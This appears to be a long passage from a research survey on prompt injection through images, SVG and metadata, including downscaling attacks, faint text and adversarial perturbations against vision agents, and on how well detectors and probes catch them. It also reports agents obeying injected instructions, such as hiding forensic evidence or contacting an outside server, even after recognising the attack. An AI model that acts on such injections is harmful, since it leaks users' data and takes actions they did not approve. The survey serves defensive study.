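Some vulnerability records also concern images that an agent produces. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a 2025 flaw in Cursor, a code editor that could draw diagrams from text in a language called Mermaid. The diagrams could include images from any web address, so an attacker who had already misled the agent with an instruction placed elsewhere could use them to leak private data, much as Rovo leaked data through the addresses it opened.

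### How strong are the demonstrations?

Researchers have tested hidden instructions in SVG code and image metadata far less than those in HTML or PDFs. A single paper, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), reports that 65.1% of 3,000 injection trials succeeded with documents for industrial tasks such as customs and hazard classification. Most public evidence on SVG and metadata comes from single cases, without success rates or control runs.

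A useful experiment would put the same instruction in visible text, an SVG's desc element and a photo's caption field, confirm that the model received each copy, and count how often it followed the instruction from each place. The rates might be similar, since the extracted characters would be identical. They could differ more if the program labels the text as a caption, because the label may help the model treat it as data.

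The best documented SVG case comes from the scam page for military glasses that Unit 42 found. One of the page's injections was in a CDATA section of an SVG. XML parsers treat the characters in a CDATA section as plain text, even if they look like tags. Unit 42 suggests that language models often read such text regardless of the markup around it.

That is plausible for a model that reads the source, but CDATA doesn't hide text from people. A browser displays the text normally if it is inside a text element on the canvas. The page also contained 23 other injections with the same aim, so even if an AI ad reviewer had approved it, nobody could tell whether the SVG was responsible.

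*manchurian-agent-poc* (richfrem, 2026), code published on GitHub, is the closest thing to a demonstration for image metadata. According to its entry in the vulnerability database Vulners, it shows that AI agents execute instructions from the metadata of JPEG and MP3 files. The entry lists no agent, model or success rate, so it is little more than a reason to run a proper test. Bowbridge's story in SecurityWeek about a supplier's quote is no stronger as evidence, and it concerned a document's metadata, not an image's.

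Tests with other file types show that agents can act on text that a program extracts from an upload. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* describes Pandora, an agent with unrestricted code execution and internet access that the security company Trend Micro built for experiments. Park's team uploaded a Word CV containing Python code. Pandora extracted the document's contents into the model's context, ran the code and sent data to an outside server. The attack needed a specially written user request, so it is less worrying than one that works with an ordinary question.

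Breitinger and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They connected an agent running Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, to Autopsy, a program for examining seized disks, and planted notes on the disks as ordinary text files. The investigator asked whether the disk contained any pictures classified as rhinos. The disk contained two, but a note claimed that an automated analysis had identified the animals as triceratops and told readers to disregard the rhino label. The agent answered that there were none.

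Gemma can interpret images, but the software between it and Autopsy returned every file as text, so Gemma couldn't look at the photos to check. Unlike in an ordinary image upload, an agent with such a tool can't see the picture but might well be able to read a caption stored in the same file. The agent did mention the note in its answer, which would have given a careful investigator the chance to open the photos.

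In two further runs, the investigator had given the agent more tools. After reading one note, the agent wrote a file on the investigator's computer declaring the evidence unreliable. After reading another, it contacted an outside server, which could alert a suspect. The model's reasoning before that contact included the possibility that the note was an attack, but it still followed the instructions. Each result comes from a single run.

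## What if the instruction is in the pixels?

Metadata reaches a model only if some program extracts it, but a vision model always receives the picture itself. If the paper supplier's product photo includes a sign with a sentence addressed to AI assistants, the file stores the letters only as pixels whose colours differ from their surroundings.

A text filter can't detect an instruction that appears only in an image's pixels. It can check a page's HTML and a photo's caption, find nothing harmful, and pass the photo to a model that reads the instruction on a sign in the picture. An operator can run OCR on the photo first and filter the extracted text, but this helps only if the OCR program finds the words the model reads. The program may miss faint letters or process the photo at a different size than the model does.

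Some pictures also convey instructions without any letters. NVIDIA's post *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles, one of which shows a printer, a person waving and a globe. A model read this as "print hello world", a standard beginner's programming exercise, and wrote the program. People can see the pictures, but OCR would return nothing. The post reports demonstrations without success rates.

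Instructions in pixels differ mainly in what people can see, and therefore in who might catch them.

| Method | What a person sees | What OCR finds in the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | The instruction | Usually the instruction |
| Faint text | Usually only the picture | Depends on the contrast and the program |
| Text that appears after resizing | A picture without the instruction | Usually nothing |
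| Perturbation, a pattern of small colour changes | The picture, perhaps slightly grainy | Nothing, because there is no text |

### Readable text

A readable instruction can work because agents open many pictures that nobody else looks at. But a model that can read an instruction doesn't always follow it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025), every model tested could report the instruction written across a photo of a tiger, but only the largest, such as GPT-4 and the 72-billion-parameter Llava, followed it.

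This seems to conflict with the summarization tests by Khodayari and colleagues, in which small models followed injections most often. The results probably differ because Zhu's small models were older and bad at following any instruction in a picture. Training a model to resist injected instructions matters only if the model is capable of following them.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models. In each of 100 tasks, a user asked a question about a scanned document, and the attacker added a line of text at the top of the scan. The attacker wanted the model to call a tool the user had not asked for, using an exact tool name and arguments. Text that simply described the attacker's goal succeeded in 0% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

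The researchers then wrote text that specified the output they wanted from the target model instead of arguing for a different task, and had a second language model keep rewriting it in response to the target's answers. Success rose to 47% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and to 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the first two, nearly all of the gain came from the rewriting. Without it, the new text succeeded in only 4% and 6% of tasks. As with MUZZLE's injections on web pages, tests with fixed wording would have made these models look much safer than they were.

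The attacker knew the user's question and had up to 1,600 attempts per task against the actual model. When Chen and colleagues moved the finished text to a different document with a different question, it still succeeded in 30% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They also tried to make the models reveal personal information from the developer's instructions, which told the models to keep it private. This succeeded in at least 90% of tasks on all three models. The information appeared in the model's answer, so an attacker would still need a way to see that answer.

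Chen and colleagues simulated an agent called OpenClaw in a public channel on Discord, a chat service, where strangers could send it messages and pictures. They tried to make it overwrite one of the files it loads as trusted instructions whenever it starts. OpenClaw's prompts include a warning not to obey outside content. Text messages alone never succeeded with GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messages combined with pictures succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then sent one such pair to a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it downloaded and ran their script.

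### Text too faint for people

On 1 October 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave reported a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet users can screenshot a page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes a page with an instruction in faint light blue on a yellow background. A person looking at the page would probably miss it.

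When the user took a screenshot, Comet recognised the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model then followed the instruction and used the browser's tools for the attacker. Because the assistant works inside the user's browser, it can reach any account the user is signed in to.

Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR but couldn't confirm it, because the browser's code isn't public. Comet could have run a text filter on the words if an OCR program extracted them, but not if the model read them directly from the pixels, because then Comet never had them as ordinary text. Brave makes a competing browser, and the post describes a single demonstration with no success rate. The post is still good evidence that a screenshot can give a model words the user did not see, which is a problem for anyone relying on render-only input.

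Faint text can work because software compares pixels as numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and software can detect a difference of 8 between a letter and its background as exactly as a difference of 200. Zhu tested faint text on 500 photos of cats and dogs. The model, Llava-Next-72B, had to choose the animal's breed from four options, and each photo contained a faint instruction to name a particular wrong one.

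| Largest change to any colour value | Model named the attacker's breed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6% |
| 16 | 65.4% |
| 32 | 76.6% |

Without the text, the model was right 91% of the time, so it could have named the attacker's breed by accident in at most 9% of cases. The figures are the best Zhu found after trying several font sizes and numbers of repetitions. Zhu describes the text as very hard to notice at the lowest setting but did not test this on people. At a setting of 32, an attentive viewer might well spot it.

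### Text that appears when software shrinks the picture

Many AI systems shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. An attacker can design a picture so that an instruction appears only in the small version the model gets, not in the original the user sees.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour sampling. Suppose a photo measures 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and the software reduces it by four in each direction, to 500 by 500. It divides the photo into blocks of four by four pixels, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other fifteen:

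share of pixels that count = 1 / (4 × 4) = 6.25%

About 6% of the pixels therefore decide everything in the small picture. Say that fifteen pixels in a block have a brightness of 40, which is dark, and the one that the software copies has a brightness of 200. A person looking at the full photo sees roughly the average of the block:

(15 × 40 + 200) / 16 = 50

The block looks dark to the person, but the model receives a bright pixel. Across thousands of blocks, these differences can form letters. If the software averaged all sixteen pixels instead, it would also get 50, and no letters would appear.

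Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, combine several neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can still influence the result by changing the pixels with the most weight. Implementations vary between software libraries, so a picture designed for one may fail on another.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published in August 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, describes working attacks of this kind. The researchers first sent each system test patterns, such as checkerboards, to work out how it shrank pictures. Their attacks worked against Google's Gemini through its website, its API and the command-line agent Gemini CLI. They also worked against Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's site for developers) and Genspark, an agent from another company.

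The attack on Gemini CLI did the most damage. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email, using the default configuration. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. Gemini CLI shrank it, the model read the instruction that appeared, and Zapier sent the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address.

Gemini CLI did not ask the user to approve any of this, because its default configuration marked Zapier as trusted and approved all of its tool calls automatically. Resizing the image only got the instruction to the model, and the automatic approval let the model act on it. A confirmation step would at least have given the user a chance to notice that the model was emailing a stranger in response to a question about a picture.

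Trail of Bits advises developers to stop shrinking pictures and limit the dimensions of uploads instead. If they have to shrink a picture, it recommends showing the user the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original instead. A preview is useful when a person uploads one picture and looks at it, but much less so when an agent opens fifty product photos by itself. The report's strongest recommendation, which covers both situations, is that text in a picture should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

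### How much shrinking does it take?

Trail of Bits had to know how each system shrank pictures. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to do without that knowledge. They used an image generator to work large letter shapes into busy textures such as foliage or woven fabric. The texture disguises the letters at full size, but shrinking the picture blurs the texture and leaves the letter shapes visible.

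The researchers made 300 test pictures by combining 30 instructions with 10 kinds of scene. They asked four models to describe each picture and report any text in it, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then at a smaller size. An attack counted as successful if the model missed the instruction in the large version and found it in the small one.

| Model | Success at 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7% |
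| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% |

The average was 58.75% for pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which is not much bigger than a desktop icon. It fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128, 6.85% at 224 by 224, and 5.60% at 336 by 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size as a stress test and don't assume that real services shrink pictures that far. An attacker would need a service that makes tiny thumbnails and gives those to the model.

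These percentages also measure only whether a model can read the instruction when told to look for text. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and had agents use the pages. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs, up from 37.33% at baseline, but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. GPT-4o's rate of harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. If each figure comes from the 300 test cases, harmful actions rose from 7 runs to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, and either increase could be due to chance.

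### Perturbations that contain no text

A perturbation is a set of colour changes that an algorithm calculates to push a model towards a particular output. Nobody can read the pattern at any size. In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) apply perturbations to whole web pages to try to make an agent that works from screenshots perform an action they choose, usually a click at a particular point on the screen.

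They look for the perturbation δ that minimizes

−Σ log p(target action | user's request, screenshot of page + δ, earlier actions)

while keeping every change to a colour value within 16 of the original. The sum runs over many plausible requests, invented histories of earlier actions and, if the attacker wants, several types of monitor. Johnson and colleagues' search for triggers had the same kind of objective, but they had to choose from a fixed list of tokens. Colour values can change by small amounts, so an algorithm can follow the model's gradients step by step. WebInject does this 2,500 times for each perturbation.

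The main difficulty is that a screenshot doesn't record the exact colours the page specifies. The computer first adjusts them to suit the monitor, and gradients can't pass through that adjustment. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to imitate the adjustment and calculated the gradients through the network. Perturbations made without accounting for the adjustment failed every time.

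An early version of *EnvInjection* reports that its attack succeeded between 96.3% and 97.5% of the time on five open models with at most 11 billion parameters. Pop-ups with written instructions succeeded between 2.5% and 34.5% of the time on the same models. Rewording the user's request made little difference. An attack counted as successful only if the model named the exact action the attacker wanted. The main tests used a single type of monitor.

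To get these results, the attacker must have the model's weights, know what kind of monitor the agent uses and guess roughly what the user will ask. The attacker must also be able to change the page's source code, because the page has to redraw itself with the altered colours. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic on a site like Amazon. Someone with that much control could also add hidden text or move a button, so the perturbation is mainly useful against agents that see only screenshots.

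In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks for assuming such broad control. Their attacker is an advertiser or merchant who can supply only one picture on a trusted site. The attacker still needs the model's weights, which the researchers consider realistic because many people run agents on open models to save money.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attacker in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. They altered one listing's picture, such as a product photo or a tutor's profile picture, so that the agent would choose that listing over others that also fitted the user's request. They ran 2,250 tasks, most of them on 13 public websites, and replaced the picture only in their own browser so that no real customer saw it. The agent clicked the attacker's listing in 91.9% of the tasks. It had chosen a different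 listing in every task when the picture was unaltered. SeeAct, the agent that Liao and colleagues had also attacked, went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9% of its tasks.

The 91.9% applies to page layouts that the researchers had used to calculate the perturbation. An attacker can't control how a shop arranges its search results, but changing the layout reduced success only slightly. When the listing appeared in a new position or next to different competitors, success with SeeAct fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and type of site.

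Han and colleagues also tried giving page elements random identifiers, which had worked well against Choi and colleagues' fake buttons. On shopping tasks, this reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents' accuracy on normal tasks fell from 100% to 15.9%. The models they tested were small and mostly from 2024 or earlier, and apparently couldn't copy six-character codes reliably. Newer models should be much better at this, so random identifiers may be more practical now than this test suggests.

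Judging an attack by what happens on the computer is a stricter test than judging it by the model's output. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed small altered patches in screenshots given to open computer-use agents. Over 600 cases, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time judged by the model's output and 20.3% judged by what then happened on the computer. WebInject's success rates are based on the model's output.

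### Do the attacks transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect?

The weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so an attacker has to calculate a perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether WebInject transfers between models in this way. Han and colleagues tested their own perturbations on other open models. These succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on close relatives of the original model, such as a later version, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families.

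Chen and colleagues provide the best test on commercial models of 2026. They used the same 100 tool-call tasks to test their own readable text and three ways of calculating perturbations on open models. Two of the three never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the researchers put no limit on how much they could change the picture. The third succeeded in 10% of tasks on Gemini and none on Claude or GPT-5.5.

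Perturbations that change how a model describes a picture transfer far better between models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three open image encoders to alter photos so that models would describe a different scene, such as a market. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. It counted as successful if another model scored the similarity between the target model's description and a description of the intended scene above 0.5. Letting the target model reason for longer didn't reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with a lot of it.

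Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, obtained similar results in another way. They covered parts of a picture one at a time, recorded how an open model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected the description most. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the best case, the perturbation succeeded 93% of the time on a commercial model they had not queried beforehand.

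| Attack | What the model had to do | Models the attacker had not used in preparation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text refined on Claude Opus 4.7, Chen and colleagues | Make an exact tool call | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% and 39% |
| Perturbations tested by Chen and colleagues | Make an exact tool call | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% to 10% |
| Perturbation, Han and colleagues | Choose the attacker's listing | Open models from other families | 4.5% to 23.8% |
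| Text that appears at 64 by 64 pixels, Zhao and colleagues | Report the hidden text | Four commercial models | 54% to 63% |
| Perturbation, Nie and colleagues | Describe a different scene | Ten commercial models | 77% on average |
| Perturbation, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Describe a different scene | Three commercial models | Up to 93% |

The required output probably explains most of the difference. Thousands of sentences would count as a description of a market, and image encoders trained on similar data represent a market in similar ways. A tool call needs the right function name and arguments, and a single wrong character can make it fail. Chen and colleagues suggest that small differences in how models split text into tokens and format their answers are enough to stop a perturbation calculated on another model from working.

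Words transfer between models more easily than perturbations do because every capable model reads the same language. Zhu compared the two on Llava-Next-72B, allowing the same maximum change to each pixel. At the largest change allowed, faint text made the model name the breed the attacker chose in 76.6% of photos. Perturbations calculated on a smaller Llava model, or on the image encoder that the two models share, did so in 5.4% to 12.6%. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses therefore has good reason to write an instruction in the picture instead of calculating a perturbation.

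A false description can do harm even without an instruction. If a perturbation makes cheap paper look like a premium brand, an agent told to buy the premium brand may order the wrong product while trying to do what the user asked. Nie and colleagues tested a comparable case by asking models to screen pictures for violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking material. Their perturbations reduced the share of unsafe pictures caught from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

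## How well do detectors find hidden instructions?

An operator can try to catch a hidden instruction before the agent acts on it. Some detectors examine the wording of the extracted text, some look for suspicious features in the file's structure, and some check whether a person could see the text. Others monitor the model's internal activations while it processes the content.

Researchers score detectors mainly by recall, the share of injected files that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged files that really contain an injection. F1 combines the two:

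F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that the detector flags. Precision and F1 depend on how common injections are in the test collection. Researchers usually put an injection in a third or more of their test files, a far larger share than on the web, so a detector with a high F1 can still raise many false alarms in ordinary use.

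### Judging the wording

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, November 2025) introduced 14,719 test pages. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. The team took text that Perplexity's agent had read on real sites, removed personal details and put the text in new HTML. They added attacks to about half of the pages. They also added innocent comments, hidden form fields and similar elements to nearly all the pages, including the harmless ones, so that a detector couldn't treat hidden markup as proof of an attack.

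The detectors received each page's full HTML. The table shows results on the 3,680 pages that the researchers reserved for testing.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, 22 million parameters | 97.5% | 21.3% | 35.0% |
| PromptGuard-2, 86 million parameters | 98.3% | 22.1% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 93.5% | 80.1% | 86.3% |
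| BrowseSafe's tuned detector | 97.8% | 84.1% | 90.4% |

PromptGuard-2, Meta's small filter, was nearly always right when it flagged a page, but it missed almost four in five attacks. It also missed all of Choi and colleagues' data injections. Sonnet's score is slightly inflated because the model refused to answer on 669 pages and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection.

The tuned detector had the advantage of training on 11,039 pages from the same collection. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues retrained it without certain kinds of page. It did just as well on websites it had not seen. Its F1 fell to 86.3% on unfamiliar types of attack and to 78.8% on unfamiliar placements within the page, which is lower than GPT-5 scored on the full test without special training.

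Placement also affected the other models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that a detector correctly lets through. Across more than 20 of these models, it averaged about 92% for instructions in data attributes and hidden form fields, 91% for comments, 87% for text hidden by CSS and 75% for instructions worked into a visible paragraph. It was even lower for footers, but only 15 test pages had an instruction there.

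Hiding an instruction from people can therefore make it easier for a detector to find, provided the detector gets the HTML. There is little innocent reason to put a command in a hidden form field, whereas visible paragraphs often contain instructions for readers.

Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest of the eleven types to detect, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.0%. The easiest were requests for the developer's hidden instructions, at 85.0%. Accuracy also varied with wording, from about 85% for open commands to about 75% for instructions that avoided the usual phrases and resembled ordinary business text.

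In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (2025), Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa report that 36% of the attacks they tried got past the tuned detector. They ran the tests at Lasso, a security company that sells its own protection for AI systems.

A weakness of the 2025 collection is its synthetic attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of them with real ones. The new collection has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of which contain an injection that Perplexity's agent encountered on a live website between September 2025 and September 2026. The pages in each pair are the same except that one lacks the injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of site.

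The researchers also converted each page to Markdown, a simple text format, and to an accessibility tree, and checked that the injection was still there. They trained a new detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with only 0.8 billion parameters.

| Detector | HTML: F1 | HTML: false positives | Markdown: F1 | Markdown: false positives | Accessibility tree: F1 | Accessibility tree: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
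| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3% | 1.4% | 93.3% | 7.4% | 93.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6% | 14.3% | 91.3% | 15.1% | 91.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5% | 4.0% | 84.9% | 3.8% | 84.4% | 4.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the 16 general models but flagged about one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard had a higher F1 than either and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

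BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate was more than five times as high on Markdown as on HTML, though both contained the same injection. This fits the argument that flattening discards useful evidence. But GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on both, so detectors don't necessarily do worse on Markdown. BrowseSafe-Guard may also have learned to recognise traces that the researchers' software left in the HTML when it inserted the injections, which would have inflated its HTML score.

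Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page in their collection only if at least four of the six answers were yes. This probably excluded the subtlest attacks, which such models tend to miss, so recall on real attacks is likely to be lower than on this collection.

### Judging the structure of a PDF

In July 2026, Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested whether a detector that inspected a PDF before flattening could use the file's drawing commands as evidence of hidden instructions. They generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. A third of the files contained an injection, hidden by methods such as white text, tiny type and off-page placement. The others were clean originals and harmless variants matched to the injected files.

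All versions of a document went into the same part of the data, so no detector could train on one version and be tested on another. The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones.

| Detector | What it examined | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 39.0% |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 50.2% |
| Hand-written rules | Not specified | 62.3% |
| XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees | Structure | 65.1% |
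| Hybrid detector | Structure and cleaned text | 96.0% |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 100% |

The word-frequency model's perfect score came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had wrapped every injection in a fixed marker containing a sample ID, to check that it survived extraction. When they audited the model, they found these markers and other artificial phrases among the words it relied on most. A real attacker would not include the markers, so the researchers removed them from the text they gave the hybrid detector and did not count the perfect score as evidence.

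The hybrid missed only 2 of the 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms. Its accuracy on the injected files and their harmless matched variants was 95.9%, which implies that all or nearly all of the false alarms were on those variants. It therefore flagged about 8% of the variants, which are the harmless files most similar to an attack, twice the rate for harmless files overall. But it scored the injected file higher in every matched pair, so a stricter threshold might remove some of the false alarms.

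The structural models' low scores suggest that odd formatting alone isn't a reliable sign of an attack. Adding text probably helps because harmless PDFs can also contain invisible words. But the paper reports no text-only model trained on the cleaned text, so it's unclear how much the structural evidence contributed to the 96.0%. That evidence was the main reason for inspecting PDFs before flattening them.

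The hybrid also performed poorly on some hiding methods that were not in its training data. One spells out a message in an acrostic, which needs no invisible text. On these files, the detector ranked the injected version above the harmless one only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. All the documents were synthetic and one page long, so its false-positive rate could be quite different on real contracts or scanned reports.

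### Comparing the file with its picture

PhantomLint, the tool that Murray built to find hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, looks for the mismatch directly. If software can extract a sentence but OCR can't find it in a picture of the same place, a person probably can't see it either. On the paper supplier's price list, it would work like this:

1. The tool splits the page into blocks. On a web page, each piece of text in the DOM is a block, so the supplier's hidden sentence is separate from the prices.
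2. It compares the meaning of each block with ten sample phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It skips the prices, which are nothing like them. Suppose it finds the hidden sentence suspicious.
3. It renders the page and crops the picture to the smallest area that contains the suspicious block. Because the sentence is white on white, the cropped picture looks blank.
4. It blurs any low-contrast areas and runs OCR on the result, which finds no words.
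5. It lists the words in the extracted block that OCR did not find. Here, that is the whole sentence.
6. It raises an alarm because the missing words overlap with the suspicious ones.

If the supplier had printed the sentence in black, OCR would have found it and PhantomLint would not have flagged it. The tool can therefore pass an article that only quotes injected prompts. It also doesn't have to identify how the author hid the text, because white type, a covering image and an altered font all make the extracted words differ from the page image.

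The blurring is necessary because Tesseract, the tool's OCR program, can read almost-white text that people miss, even letters with a colour value of 254 on a background of 255. Without blurring, the tool would classify such text as visible. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes these slight differences. The right amount is a matter of judgement, since too little lets faint injections pass as visible text, while too much could make the tool classify legible pale grey text as hidden.

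Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. The first 26 were made for the test and covered nine ways of hiding text. PhantomLint detected the prompt in all 26. Murray then collected 119 real documents that contained prompts. PhantomLint found all 113 hidden prompts and did not flag the six visible ones.

The perfect recall is weak evidence that PhantomLint would catch hidden prompts with unusual wording. Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases typical of hidden prompts, and several of those phrases are also among the tool's ten samples. Prompts with unusual wording were therefore less likely to enter the test, and they are also less likely to set off the tool. PhantomLint might also miss the price-list sentence, because its samples mostly concern paper reviews and job applications.

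The remaining 3,257 documents were papers accepted for the ICML 2025 conference. PhantomLint flagged three, all false alarms caused by OCR errors, such as misread non-English letters and very small print. This gives a false-positive rate of about 0.092%, though with only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.27%. Nobody inspected the other papers by hand, so the test can't show whether the tool missed any hidden prompts.

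PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. That is fast enough for a conference but too slow for an agent that opens dozens of pages for one task. On web pages, it examines pieces of text in the DOM, so by Murray's description it would not check comments, ARIA labels or HTTP headers, and it can't detect an instruction that exists only in an image.

### Reading the model's internal states

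A probe uses activations that the model produces anyway, so it could avoid the extra computation of rendering pages. Ye and colleagues used probes to study which role a model assigned to a passage. Other researchers have trained probes to detect when a model has just read an injection, which could let an operator stop the agent before its next action.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested whether such a probe really detects malicious content. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and replayed 80 recorded web tasks. They added an injection to one step of each task, as a visible banner on the screenshot, as text in the accessibility tree or as text returned by a tool. They trained a separate probe for each type of injection and tested it on 20 tasks not used in training.

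They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen attacked step a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The banner probe reached 0.998. The researchers then replaced the malicious banner with harmless ones in the same position, font and colour, and ran the probe again.

| Banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
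|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | Not applicable |
| Scrambled text of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. It had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on the screen, so it would raise false alarms on any site with a cookie notice or an advertisement. Given the 0.718 result, it may also have learned something about meaning, but Li and colleagues used only five different harmless instructions, and the scrambled text kept the malicious text's punctuation and capitals.

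The probes for the accessibility tree and tool results scored 0.705 and 0.771. To catch 95% of the attacks, they would have had to flag 75% and 84% of the clean steps. A simple model that received four numbers about each step and none of its content scored 1.000. One of those numbers was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step, which reveals whether the step contains an attack. Operators couldn't use this model as a detector because they wouldn't have a clean version for comparison, but its result shows that a high score on such a test doesn't require understanding the text. When the researchers inserted harmless text of similar length, the probes rated it as more suspicious than the real injection in 70% and 85% of the tasks.

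The study used one small model and 20 test tasks, and the researchers chose these checks after seeing the 0.998 result. But the problem seems to extend beyond this model. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes on six text agents relied partly on the position, length and formatting of the injected text. It also describes training probes without these shortcuts.

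A less reliable probe may still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a system that, when its probe flags a possible injection, has the model reason about it before continuing. A false alarm then adds some computation, whereas blocking the page could ruin the task.

Such a reminder could help because models sometimes obey instructions they can recognise as attacks. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when asked to look for one. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. A model's score as a detector is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent.

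### Asking a model to inspect a picture

Altered images need a different kind of detector because they may contain no text to judge or compare. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) shows a second vision model the image and four worked examples, then asks the model whether the image is an attack. Li and Li tested this with three models on 500 screenshots altered by WebInject, the attack that slightly changes a page's colours to make an agent click at a chosen point.

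| Model | Detected with a general prompt | Detected with a specialised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.2% | 99.8% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 11.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.2% | 67.0% |

The specialised prompt tells the model to look for unnatural grain and colour shifts before it reads any text, and then to check whether the visual findings and the text fit together. The improvement suggests that these models can detect the alterations but normally ignore them. However, the prompt describes the kind of noise that WebInject produces, so the results may not apply to attacks that look different.

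None of the three models raised a false alarm on 500 harmless images. But these came from a pool of 1,072 images, 1,000 of which were photographs of yoga poses. A model could distinguish altered web pages from yoga photographs without detecting any alteration. The important test would be to distinguish altered pages from ordinary ones, which may have their own compression noise and colour gradients.

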